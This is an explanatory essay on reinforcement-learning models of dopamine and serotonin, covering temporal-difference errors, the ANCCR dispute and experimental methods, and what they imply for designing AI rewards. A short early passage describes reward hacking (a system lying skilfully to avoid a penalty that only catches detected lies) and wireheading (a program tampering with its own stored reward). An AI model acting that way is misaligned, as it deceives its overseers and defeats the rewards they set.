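# What computational models of dopamine and serotonin imply for AI value learning

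## What reward, value and neuromodulators are

Dopamine and serotonin are chemicals that small groups of neurons release widely through the brain. Neuroscientists often use the mathematics of reinforcement learning to describe what these chemicals do. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how learners find out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers use the same mathematics to train AI systems. If the brain learns from something like a reward signal, does knowing how it does this show us how to give an AI good motives?

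Some researchers hope that studying the brain's rewards will help them design rewards for AI. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that the rewards built into the human brain lead, at least sometimes, to compassion and respect for norms, and that an account of how this happens might be a starting point for AI. He says hardly anybody is working on it. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, while the rest covers how to maximize it, and he sees the same imbalance in the neuroscience that AI researchers read. Whether a finding about the brain bears on motives therefore depends on which part of the learner it describes.

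### The parts of a reinforcement learner

The *reward function* is the rule that sets how much reward a learner receives at each moment. In an animal, it amounts to innate likes and dislikes, such as liking food and disliking a cold, wet floor. Suppose a cupboard door creaks, a cat walks to the kitchen, somebody opens a tin, and the cat eats. In this example, the meal gives a reward of 10 and nothing else in the sequence gives any.

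The *value function*, V(s) for short, is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation s. Reward that comes later usually counts for less, so each step of delay multiplies it by a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

V(s) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. With γ at 0.9, standing beside the open tin is worth 10 to the cat. Waiting in the kitchen one step earlier is worth 9, and lying on the sofa as the cupboard creaks is worth 8.1. The creak has value only because food tends to follow it, since the sound itself is not a reward.

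A *policy* is the rule by which the learner chooses actions, in this case "go to the kitchen when the door creaks". Many learners have an *actor-critic* design, in which the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic) are separate parts. The critic provides a running measure of whether things have just gone better or worse than expected. The usual measure is the *temporal-difference error*, which is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. When a kitten first follows the noise and finds an open tin, the error is positive, and the actor becomes more likely to choose the same walk again.

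A value function can be wrong because it is an estimate of future reward. If the owner moves the tins to a different cupboard, the old cupboard's creak keeps its value of 8.1 for a few evenings, and the cat walks to the kitchen for nothing until the estimate falls. The reward function defines what is being estimated, so it can't be wrong in this sense. One can only object to it by some outside standard, as a vet might if the cat were overweight. Byrnes gives the example of a game-playing program such as AlphaZero, which keeps getting better at winning if it is rewarded with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs are swapped, the same program keeps getting better at losing, with no change to its learning rule.

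Researchers have not settled what the reward function is in a living animal. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield) counts its origin among the open problems for reinforcement learning as a model of animal behaviour. Lecture slides by de Font Reaulx lay out one proposal, that reward in people is the satisfaction of goals they have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This proposal faces a regress, because acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning already needs something to aim at. Treating innate likes and dislikes as the reward avoids the regress, but then most of what people say they live for is learned rather than part of the reward. A more basic doubt is whether reward can capture every goal. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that it can, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan,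 2024) lists that assumption among the field's dogmas.

Designers of AI systems write the reward function, but it can still go wrong. *Reward hacking* is collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying, which in practice can only penalize getting caught, so a system can avoid it by lying well. *Wireheading* is reward hacking by tampering with one's own reward signal or its inputs. Textbook theory excludes this by assumption. The lecture notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* place the computation of reward outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it at will. In a real machine, the reward is a stored number that a capable program might be able to reach. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a learned motive agrees with the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. For example, a cat that had learned to want the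 cupboard open, rather than to want the food, would behave like any other cat until the food was kept somewhere else.

### Two meanings of "value learning"

In reinforcement learning, "value learning" means learning V(s), the forecast of reward. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue, the term means getting a system to learn and adopt what people care about. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) uses it in this second sense, to mean automatically inferring people's value systems.

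The two meanings of "value" also differ mathematically. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines values as "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour". Fairness would be an example. Each value has a function that scores every option by how well it accords with that value, and a person's value system is a ranking of the options based on those scores. V(s) concerns only future reward, which does not appear in this definition.

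The two meanings of "value learning" are easy to confuse. In neuroscience, it means learning to predict reward, which dopamine helps an animal do. In AI alignment, it means getting a machine to adopt what people care about, which is the central difficulty. So even though dopamine drives value learning in the brain, it doesn't follow that an AI with something like dopamine would be easier to align. Pickpockets and nurses both need to predict reward, and a pickpocket who gets better at it will steal more effectively without coming to care about other people.

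The two meanings of "value" are connected in inverse reinforcement learning, an alignment technique that infers the reward function that would explain people's behavior. Knowing what human reward functions are like could help with this inference, but even a perfect inference would only be a fact about people. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim (2018) warns here of the naturalistic fallacy, which is to infer how things ought to be from how they are, and argues that research on "value alignment" had worked on alignment and neglected value.

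Even so, the learning machinery is not morally neutral. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) examines what it calls the "simple thesis", that engineers could first solve the technical problem of alignment and then load whatever values they liked. Reinforcement learners push a quantity as high as it will go, which suits some values badly. People want enough respect, for instance, rather than the greatest possible deference. A finding about how brains learn might therefore matter to motives indirectly, by changing which values a system can hold, but someone would have to show that it did.

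### Neuromodulators and how researchers study them

Most fast signalling in the brain crosses a synapse, a narrow junction between two neurons, within about a millisecond and reaches only the receiving cell. Dopamine and serotonin instead work mostly by volume transmission, as described in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024). A neuron releases the chemical into the space between cells, where it diffuses and acts on nearby cells that have the right receptors. *Neuromodulators* are chemicals that small groups of neurons release widely and that change how other neurons respond and learn. They include dopamine, serotonin, norepinephrine and acetylcholine.

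Few neurons make dopamine. The two main groups lie side by side in the midbrain, and *Molecular determinants of selective dopaminergic vulnerability in Parkinson's disease* (Brichta and Greengard, 2014) collects published counts for both. Humans have roughly 200,000 to 420,000 dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra and 60,000 to 65,000 in the ventral tegmental area, while mice have about 8,000 to 12,000 in each. Both groups send fibres to the striatum, a deep brain region that helps to learn values and select actions. Dopamine fibres take up an estimated 3% of the striatum's volume. Serotonin comes from the raphe nuclei of the brainstem. *Functional Diversity of Serotonin Neurons in the Dorsal and Median Raphe Nuclei* divides the serotonin system into nine clusters, only some of which reach the forebrain. The most important for learning is the *dorsal raphe nucleus*, which holds nearly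 half of the serotonin neurons in a rat's brain, according to *Involvement of Raphe Nuclei in Depressive-like Behaviors and Short-Term Memory*.

Modellers compare dopamine to a single number that a learning algorithm sends to all its parts, largely because the few cells that release it have a very wide reach, like a broadcasting system. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a research roadmap that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) say that neuromodulators specify whether and how much to learn. They add that the dopamine signal varies too much from region to region for one number to represent it.

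These neurons fire in two ways that the models treat separately. *Tonic* activity is slow background firing, between 0.2 and 10 spikes a second in dopamine neurons and 0.03 to 3 in serotonin neurons. *Phasic* activity is brief bursts or dips in firing. A dopamine burst is 3 to 10 spikes at a rate above 10 a second, and serotonin neurons reach about 17 a second.

Electrodes record spikes but do not easily reveal which kind of cell fired. Microdialysis draws fluid out of the brain and measures the neuromodulator directly, but each sample usually takes tens of minutes, which is too slow to detect a burst that lasts less than a second. Voltammetry detects dopamine quickly at the tip of a carbon fibre, though it works better in some parts of the striatum than in others. Many laboratories now prefer fibre photometry, which *Lights, fiber, action! A primer on in vivo fiber photometry* (Simpson,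 Akam and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail. The experimenter makes cells produce a protein that glows more brightly when a chemical such as dopamine binds to it, and measures the glow through an implanted optical fibre. *Neuromodulator Dynamics Underlying Associative Learning in the Ventral Striatum's Olfactory Tubercle* used this method to track dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine and norepinephrine in mice that were learning, unlearning and relearning what predicted a reward.

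Photometry has limits that matter for theories based on it. It collects light from all the tissue within 50 to 400 micrometres of the fibre's tip. The signal is neither a linear nor an absolute measure of dopamine, and blood flow and acidity can shift it. A jump in the signal at a cue is good evidence that dopamine rose at that moment, but it doesn't reliably show how much dopamine any one cell received. The background level is even harder to measure. Özçete and colleagues think that the steady tonic concentration of about 2 nanomolar found in older measurements is probably an artefact of averaging over many small, brief releases. Theories that give the background level its own meaning need to account for this.

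Recordings also don't show what causes what. To test this, researchers block receptors with drugs, kill the neurons with a toxin, or use *optogenetics*, in which they make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off. Drugs are the least specific of these methods, since most act on more than one system.

### Three questions for a lesson from the brain

Zador and colleagues complain that engineers draw on neuroscience "at the level of loose metaphor rather than specific mechanism". Three questions help to tell which of the two is on offer:

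1. Is the finding about the brain well supported?
2. Does the engineering advice depend on it? Some advice can be tested in software, and would stand or fall there whatever brains turned out to do.
3. Does the advice concern what a system pursues, or only how it learns and acts?

A popular argument is that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical and reinforcement learning gives an AI the equivalent of dopamine, so reward is pleasure for an AI.

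The dominant scientific view was once that dopamine causes pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that they believed this themselves until Berridge's experiments on taste. Rats, much like babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking without making the animal work for anything. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum of some rats. The animals never again ate, drank or sought any reward of their own accord, yet they still licked their lips as before when sugar solution ran into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder but did not increase their liking for it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine mediates "wanting" and not liking. Berridge's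 review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces liking to a few small "hedonic hotspots" instead.

A rat's facial expressions are an indirect measure of pleasure, and much of this work comes from the laboratory that proposed the theory, but the human evidence supports the same conclusion. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as anyone else does. The evidence from music is less clear. The review *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* cites an experiment by Ferreri and colleagues in which levodopa, from which the brain makes dopamine, strengthened people's responses to music, and risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, weakened them. Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors, so its effect is hard to attribute to dopamine alone. A brain-scanning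 study of 15 listeners, *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*, found signs of dopamine release during music but no correlation between that signal and how pleasant the listeners found the piece, though a study this small could easily miss a modest correlation. Dopamine may well contribute to some pleasures, but it is not the same thing as pleasure, and researchers who disagree about nearly everything else about dopamine tend to accept this. "We almost definitely know that dopamine is not pleasure," the neuroscientist Ali Mohebi said in an interview with Middlebrooks (2024).

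Even if the evidence had gone the other way, the conclusion about AI would not follow, because in the standard models dopamine corresponds to the prediction error, not the reward. A meal that the cat fully expects brings the full reward of 10 but a prediction error of zero. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) identifies happiness with the prediction error, in a theory it describes as very preliminary.

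The sign of the reward is also a poor guide to whether an agent feels pleasure or pain. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) considers an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps, T. Subtracting 100 from the reward at every step lowers the total for every policy by 100 × T, so the best policy stays the same. An agent whose rewards run from 1 to 10 therefore behaves exactly like one whose rewards run from −99 to −90. If positive reward were pleasure and negative reward pain, the first agent would have a pleasant life and the second a painful one, despite their identical behaviour. Tomasik doesn't conclude that such agents have no feelings that matter, but asks what, other than the sign, would distinguish pleasure from pain. Engineers can leave this question open because the answer doesn't affect how training works.

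Whether a trained system has anything like pleasure is a separate question, which researchers have begun to study by looking inside language models. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on a maze, with reward for reaching one kind of tile and a penalty for another. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated good outcomes from bad ones and also tracked success on unrelated mathematics problems. When they pushed the activity towards the bad end, the model backtracked more and reported less confidence. The same happened in a copy that had not been trained on the maze, so the maze rewards had not created this direction. Williams argues that such results do not yet distinguish pleasure from related states, such as a preference or a judgement that a goal has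 been met. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal representations of pain and pleasure shifted its choices, but states that this does not establish that the model feels either.

Knowing whether reward feels good to a machine would matter a good deal to how people ought to treat it, but it would not give the machine motives. A designer who knew for certain that reward felt good to the machine would still have to decide which events to reward.

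## Dopamine as a temporal-difference error

The best-known model of dopamine describes how an animal learns to predict rewards. In this model, a burst of dopamine is a temporal-difference error, a running measure of whether things have just gone better or worse than expected. The idea grew out of animal-learning experiments in the 1960s, was formalized in computer science in the 1980s and returned to biology in the 1990s.

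### From surprise to temporal differences

Suppose a rat learns that a light comes before food. An experimenter then plays a sound along with the light and delivers the same food as before. After many such trials, the rat still doesn't expect food when it hears the sound alone. Psychologists call this *blocking*. The rat already expected food after the light, so the food didn't surprise it, and without surprise it learned nothing about the sound.

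Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a formula in 1972. Add up the predictions of all the cues present, subtract the total from the reward that arrives, and change each cue's prediction by a fraction of the difference:

change in prediction = α × (reward − sum of predictions)

The learning rate α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. If the light already predicts 1 unit of food and 1 unit arrives, the difference is zero, so the sound's prediction stays at zero. Blocking depends on adding the predictions, which the review *The Dopamine Prediction Error* calls a summed-error term.

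The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it doesn't predict when the food will come. It also doesn't explain how a cue can gain value from another cue when there is no food. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto addressed both problems in the 1980s with a learner that predicts V, the discounted sum of all future reward. If the learner had to wait for all that reward before checking its prediction, it would need to store every step along the way. Instead, it compares each prediction with the one it makes a moment later. Similarly, a traveller whose train is delayed early in the journey can revise the expected arrival time before reaching the destination.

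If the predictions are right, the value of the present state equals the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the next state. Any gap between the two is the temporal-difference (TD) error, written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error:

new V(now) = V(now) + αδ

### A worked example

In an example trial, a cue appears, a waiting period follows, and then a reward of 1 arrives. All values start at 0. Here α is 0.5 and γ is 1, so delay does not reduce the value of a reward. The learner updates the states in the order it encounters them.

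On trial 1, moving from the cue to the waiting state gives δ = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the cue's value stays at 0. Then the reward arrives and the trial ends, giving δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the waiting state's value to 0.5. On trial 2, moving from the cue to the waiting state gives δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. This error is positive before any reward arrives because the waiting state now has a positive value, and it raises the cue's value to 0.25. The reward then gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the waiting state's value to 0.75.

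An error also occurs when the cue appears. The learner can't predict the cue, so the value just before it is 0, and the error equals the value the learner has assigned to the cue so far.

| Trial | Error as the cue appears | Error as waiting begins | Error at the reward | Cue's value after the trial | Waiting state's value after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
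| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The error at the reward halves on every trial, while the error at the cue grows towards 1. If the reward did not arrive on trial 4, the error at that moment would be δ = 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875. The waiting state's value would drop by half, to 0.4375.

### The match with dopamine neurons

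Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this algorithm with a decade of recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came after the light instead of after the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its background rate at the time the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing in the room had changed at that moment, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. Juice that came half a second early or late brought the burst back.

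The dopamine burst at the juice, its shift to the light and the dip when the juice is missing correspond to the errors in the worked example. A simulation by Schultz and colleagues reproduced all three. They also pointed out that the same signal could teach an animal how to act. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later, when it is hard to tell which turn was wrong. If each step produces its own error, the rat can repeat the actions that come with a rise in dopamine and avoid those that come with a drop. This is the actor-critic design, with dopamine carrying the critic's error signal to the actor.

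Reviewers were slow to accept the idea. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals had rejected the first paper on the monkey data seven times before it appeared in 1996.

The 1997 model used a stopgap to reproduce the timing. Schultz and colleagues gave every moment after the light its own adjustable weight, as if the light had started a long row of timers. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this. Because the timers keep running when the juice comes early, the model also predicts a dip at the usual time of the juice, which real dopamine neurons do not show.

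In *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, Starkweather and Uchida (2021) describe a repair in which the animal estimates which state it is probably in and computes its errors from that estimate. On this account, a monkey that gets its juice early infers that the trial is over and stops expecting more. Experimenters tested the idea by delivering a reward between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds after a cue, on every trial in one version of the task and on 90% of trials in another. In the 90% version, the latest rewards produced the largest dopamine responses, as expected if the animal had begun to suspect that no reward was coming. This account changes the list of states but keeps the TD equation. The freedom to choose the states helps the model fit new findings, but it also makes the model harder to refute.

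Evidence from healthy people is recent because the usual methods require surgery. In *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine in the lining of the nose while people learned to predict drinks in one task and money in another. In both tasks, the dopamine peaks moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it. When the experimenters changed the size or timing of the money without warning, the pattern soon adjusted. These results closely match TD errors, but the measurements were made far from the striatum, and dopamine in the nose need not come from the midbrain neurons that the theory describes.

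The table also contains a prediction that is harder to check. As the error moves from the reward back to the cue, it should pass through the waiting period, where it rises to 0.5 and then dies away. Harvard MCB's *Uchida Lab Connects Machine Learning Theory to Biological Brains* describes evidence that rodents' brains use TD learning. But the evidence that value passes back along a sequence of states in this way is "sparse at best", according to Krausz and colleagues.

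### Does dopamine carry the error or the value?

Blocking tests the theory more sharply than ordinary training because it separates a surprising reward from a cue that merely accompanies one. A blocked cue predicts nothing, however often it has come with reward. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports recordings of dopamine neurons during this test. Their firing did not dip when no reward followed the blocked cue, and they fired a burst when a reward did follow. The same review describes the opposite case, in which a cue had come to signal that a usual reward would be missing. After this cue, the missing reward produced no dip, while an unexpected reward produced a strong burst.

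Starkweather and Uchida review optogenetic experiments that tested whether dopamine causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking procedure and used light to activate dopamine neurons as the reward arrived. The animals then learned about the cue that would normally have been blocked, as they would if the light had supplied the missing error.

Chang and colleagues did the reverse. They trained animals to expect three food pellets from each of two cues, then presented both cues together with six pellets. The total matched what the animals expected, so neither cue should have lost value. But they silenced dopamine neurons while the animals ate the last three pellets, and afterwards the animals responded less to one of the cues. The animals had been reminded of the other cue's value during the same phase.

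Dopamine might signal V, the expected reward, rather than the error. Both quantities jump when a reward-predicting cue appears, so a dopamine burst at the cue is consistent with either. Maes and colleagues used two procedures to distinguish them, in each case briefly silencing dopamine neurons at the start of a cue that rats already associated with food.

The first procedure was second-order conditioning, in which a new cue comes before the familiar one and no food follows. Normally the new cue gains value from the familiar one. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* explains that the silencing reduced this learning. The burst therefore matters, but removing either a prediction or an error could have reduced the learning.

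The second procedure was blocking, for which the two readings predict different results. If the burst carried the rat's expectation of food, silencing it would remove that expectation. The food would then surprise the rat, and the rat would learn about the new cue presented with the familiar one. If the burst were only an error, the expectation would survive and the familiar cue would still block learning about the new one. Blocking persisted when the burst was silenced, as the error reading predicts.

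Starkweather and Uchida find the design compelling but note that the light was on only briefly, so a value signal might have recovered before the food came. They also note that Maes and colleagues did not record dopamine during the silencing, so the exact effect of the silencing on dopamine is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the error concerns reward alone. Four of its researchers also worked on Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, and the wider dispute about what dopamine signals has continued since.

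Slow changes in dopamine seemed to favour the value reading. As a rat nears a reward, dopamine in its striatum often climbs for several seconds, much as expected value would. Kim, Malik and colleagues tested this reading in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (2019; published in *Cell* in 2020). Each head-fixed mouse stood on a wheel and watched a virtual corridor move past at a constant speed until a drop of water arrived at the far end. On some trials, the researchers teleported the mouse by making the scene jump forward without warning.

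Some jumps were long and others short, but both ended at the same place, 70% of the way along. Suppose this place is worth 0.7, and the long jump starts from a place worth 0.1 and the short one from a place worth 0.4. If dopamine tracked value, it would step up to 0.7 in both cases and keep climbing to the end. If it tracked the error, it would spike by about 0.6 for the long jump and 0.3 for the short one, then fall back.

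The mice's dopamine neurons responded to the jumps with spikes that peaked, on average, at 2.25 times the height of the ordinary ramp after a long jump and 1.35 times after a short one. When Kim and colleagues froze the scene for five seconds, the signal fell to its baseline, then spiked again when the scene resumed moving. Doubling the speed of the corridor made the ramp higher and halving it made the ramp lower, although the reward at the end was always the same drop of water. The head of the laboratory adds in a later essay for The Transmitter, *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, that jumps away from the reward produced dips.

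The ramp still needs explaining, because with perfect values the error would be zero all the way along a fully predictable corridor, as in the last row of the table. A ramp can appear if the mouse's learned values rise more and more steeply near the water. Kim and colleagues found signs of this when they moved mice forward by equal distances from different starting points and saw larger spikes after jumps closer to the goal. Their results are strong evidence that dopamine follows changes in value, but they do less to explain why practice does not flatten the ramp.

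### A circuit that subtracts the recent past

For more than two decades, the theory had no known mechanism for its central subtraction. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint from Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) found a good candidate, the connection from the striatum back to the dopamine neurons. They worked mainly in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum.

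In the first experiment, mice smelled one of two odours. After one of them, the experimenters usually triggered dopamine release by shining light on dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. They had adjusted the light so that its effect matched that of a drop of water, but the mice got no water with the odour. Over days of training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and to dip when the light did not follow. One type of striatal neuron, which carries the D1 dopamine receptor, also responded increasingly strongly to the odour. These D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine release itself, so their activity looked like a prediction of it. The response of neurons with the D2 receptor did not grow in this way.

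Campbell and colleagues then tested how D1 neurons affect dopamine neurons in mice that had learned nothing about odours or rewards. They activated the D1 neurons with seven patterns of light, including steady trains of pulses and ramps up and down. The D1 neurons followed the patterns closely. The dopamine neurons fired a burst when a steady train began, fell below their baseline while it continued, and dipped again when it stopped. In effect, the circuit adds the D1 neurons' current activity and subtracts their activity a moment earlier. The initial burst is odd because some D1 neurons directly inhibit dopamine neurons. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the D1 neurons first silence other inhibitory cells, which frees the dopamine neurons to fire.

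The drop below baseline during steady stimulation fits the TD equation. If value stays at V and no reward arrives, the error is γV − V, or −(1 − γ)V, which is −0.1 when γ is 0.9 and V is 1. A circuit that measured only the rate of change would settle at zero, and a model of that kind fitted the recordings worse. The balance of excitation and inhibition might therefore set how heavily an animal discounts delayed reward.

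In a further experiment with real water, mice learned that an odour predicted a drop, and the experimenters then injected the same part of the striatum with a drug that silences neurons. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the predicted water became much larger, while the response to unpredicted water didn't change. This is what should happen if the drug removes the prediction but doesn't affect the reward.

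In the first experiment, the response to the odour and the dip at the missing light were very small, each about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues think their stimulation may have been too local or may have lacked something a natural reward provides.

Mesa (2026) collected other reservations from outside researchers in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, an article for The Transmitter. Kauê Costa wanted evidence that the stimulation changes what mice choose, since the experimenters had measured only facial movements. He added that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed, and that behaviour in more natural settings might differ. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed a rival model in which dopamine helps animals learn what causes rewards, said that the results do not entirely rule it out, because his model also involves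 taking a difference. Nathaniel Daw called the study "really beautiful" and thought it strengthened the prediction-error theory. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning works this way.

There is strong evidence for a subtraction somewhere between D1 neurons and dopamine neurons, because it appeared in untrained mice and under patterns of light that mice never encounter in nature. Evidence that this loop accounts for much of an animal's everyday learning is weaker.

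### Reward as an input

Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain sets a reward's value. The TD equation doesn't explain this, because it takes the reward, r, as an input. In 1997, Schultz and colleagues listed what a brain would need to compute the error, and the first item was "access to a measure of reward value". They wrote that in engineered systems, design goals determine the equivalent of rewards and punishments.

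In the worked example, the reward of 1 could stand for juice, money or a dose of cocaine without changing any number in the table. A poor choice of reward would not show up in the errors either, because they shrink as the predictions come to match the rewards, good or bad.

The learner can't check whether an error came from a real reward, either. Schultz and colleagues cite experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate their own dopamine pathways through an electrode, and often preferred this to food and sex. In the equation, the electrode makes δ positive while r is zero, so the update raises the value of the bar as if the rat had received a reward. Campbell and colleagues relied on this when they replaced water with light.

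Sutton and Barto drew on studies of animal learning, but their temporal-difference algorithm was already in use when Schultz and colleagues compared it with the monkey recordings. The Transmitter recounts that a program using the algorithm learned to play backgammon at a human level in the 1990s, with a reward that its programmer had chosen. The program's performance did not depend on what dopamine does in the brain.

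A single error signal also does not indicate what kind of reward produced it. Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They also noted that animals value the same thing differently as their internal state changes. So some other part of the brain has to assign a value to a mouthful of juice and lower that value once the monkey has had enough to drink.

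## The dispute over what dopamine signals

The temporal-difference account assumes that an animal keeps a running forecast of reward and that dopamine corrects it. In 2022, Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed that animals instead learn by looking back from an important event to work out what came before it. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri's essay in The Transmitter, gives the example of somebody who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant. They think back, blame the restaurant and avoid it from then on, without having needed to forecast nausea throughout the meal.

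### Looking back for causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, turned this idea into an algorithm called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), which stands for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It starts from events that matter to an animal innately, such as the taste of sugar. Suppose a bell rings 100 times in a day, and a thirsty mouse gets water 10 times, always just after a bell. The algorithm then works as follows:

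1. When water arrives, the mouse searches its memory for what came before. A bell preceded all 10 drops, so the backward association, P(bell | water), is 1.
2. The mouse compares this with how often a bell would precede water by chance. If bells rang all day long, finding one before the water would mean little.
3. Bayes' rule turns the backward association into a forecast. P(water | bell) = P(bell | water) × P(water) / P(bell), which is 1 × 10/100, or 0.1.
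4. If the link between bell and water is strong enough, the bell becomes meaningful too, and the mouse starts to look for whatever comes before bells.

In this theory, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth finding. A burst of dopamine when the water arrives starts a search for what caused the water. Once the bell has become meaningful, a burst when it rings starts a search for what caused the bell. In the TD account, the same burst is a prediction error.

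The two theories predict the same results for many of the classic experiments. In simulations, ANCCR reproduces blocking and the larger dopamine responses to larger rewards, so neither result favors one theory over the other.

### Eleven tests

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the theories make different predictions. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for TD errors had been strongest. In the simplest experiment, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals TD error, the response should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mouse learns to expect sugar there. ANCCR predicts that the response will grow, because it depends on how the mouse's running estimate of the sugar rate compares with the background rate, and both start near zero.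 The response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth can't be explained by their being slow to discover that they liked sugar.

Several of the other tests used a cue that came before the sugar:

| Experiment | TD prediction | ANCCR prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delay from cue to sugar grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Smaller burst at the cue | Little or no change | No significant change |
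| Sugar stops following the cue | Burst at the cue disappears along with the licking | Burst outlasts the licking | Burst outlasted the licking |
| A second cue sounds while the mouse awaits the sugar due after the first | Dip | Smaller burst | Smaller burst |
| Two cues in a row lead to sugar | Burst grows at the later cue first | Bursts grow at both cues together | Bursts grew together |
| Light suppresses dopamine from the later cue until the sugar | No learning, and a dip at the first cue | Slower learning, and a burst at the first cue | Every mouse learned, with a burst at the first cue |

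All eleven results went against the TD model that Jeong and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that they can't rule out every TD model, because a modeller is free to choose which states the animal distinguishes. This choice can change the model's prediction, as the third row of the table shows. A learner that treats every cue as the start of a new trial will wrongly conclude that the first drop of sugar is not coming, a mistake it would avoid if it had a separate state for "two drops on the way". In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*, the neuroscientist Joe Paton says that his group ran the same tests on TD models and could explain most of the data. He thinks the experiments may have refuted one TD model, but not the whole class.

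### Rewards without the cue

ANCCR, in which animals learn by looking back from rewards, predicts that the response to a cue will weaken when many rewards arrive without it. Qian, Burrell and colleagues tested this in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They took mice that had learned to expect a reward after a cue and gave them extra rewards between trials. The extra rewards came without warning for some mice and after a different cue for others, so ANCCR's prediction applies to both groups. Licking and dopamine at the original cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but neither changed when another cue came before them.

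A TD model can reproduce this if it suitably represents the time between trials. Unannounced rewards make the wait between trials more valuable, so the cue brings less of an improvement. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) took the results as reaffirming the TD account. The drop in licking is harder to explain, because the cue leads to a reward as reliably as before, so its value should not have fallen. According to *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, licking in such experiments follows dopamine rather than value. If so, dopamine influences the animal's immediate behavior as well as its learning.

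In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) from Namboodiri's laboratory reply that mice partly lump together cues that lead to the same reward. When a second cue announces the extra rewards, every reward still follows some cue, and this general association protects the original one. They cite as evidence that Qian's mice learned the second cue quickly. The reply is plausible, but generalization was not part of ANCCR. Adding it to explain an awkward result is much like the repairs to TD that Namboodiri criticizes.

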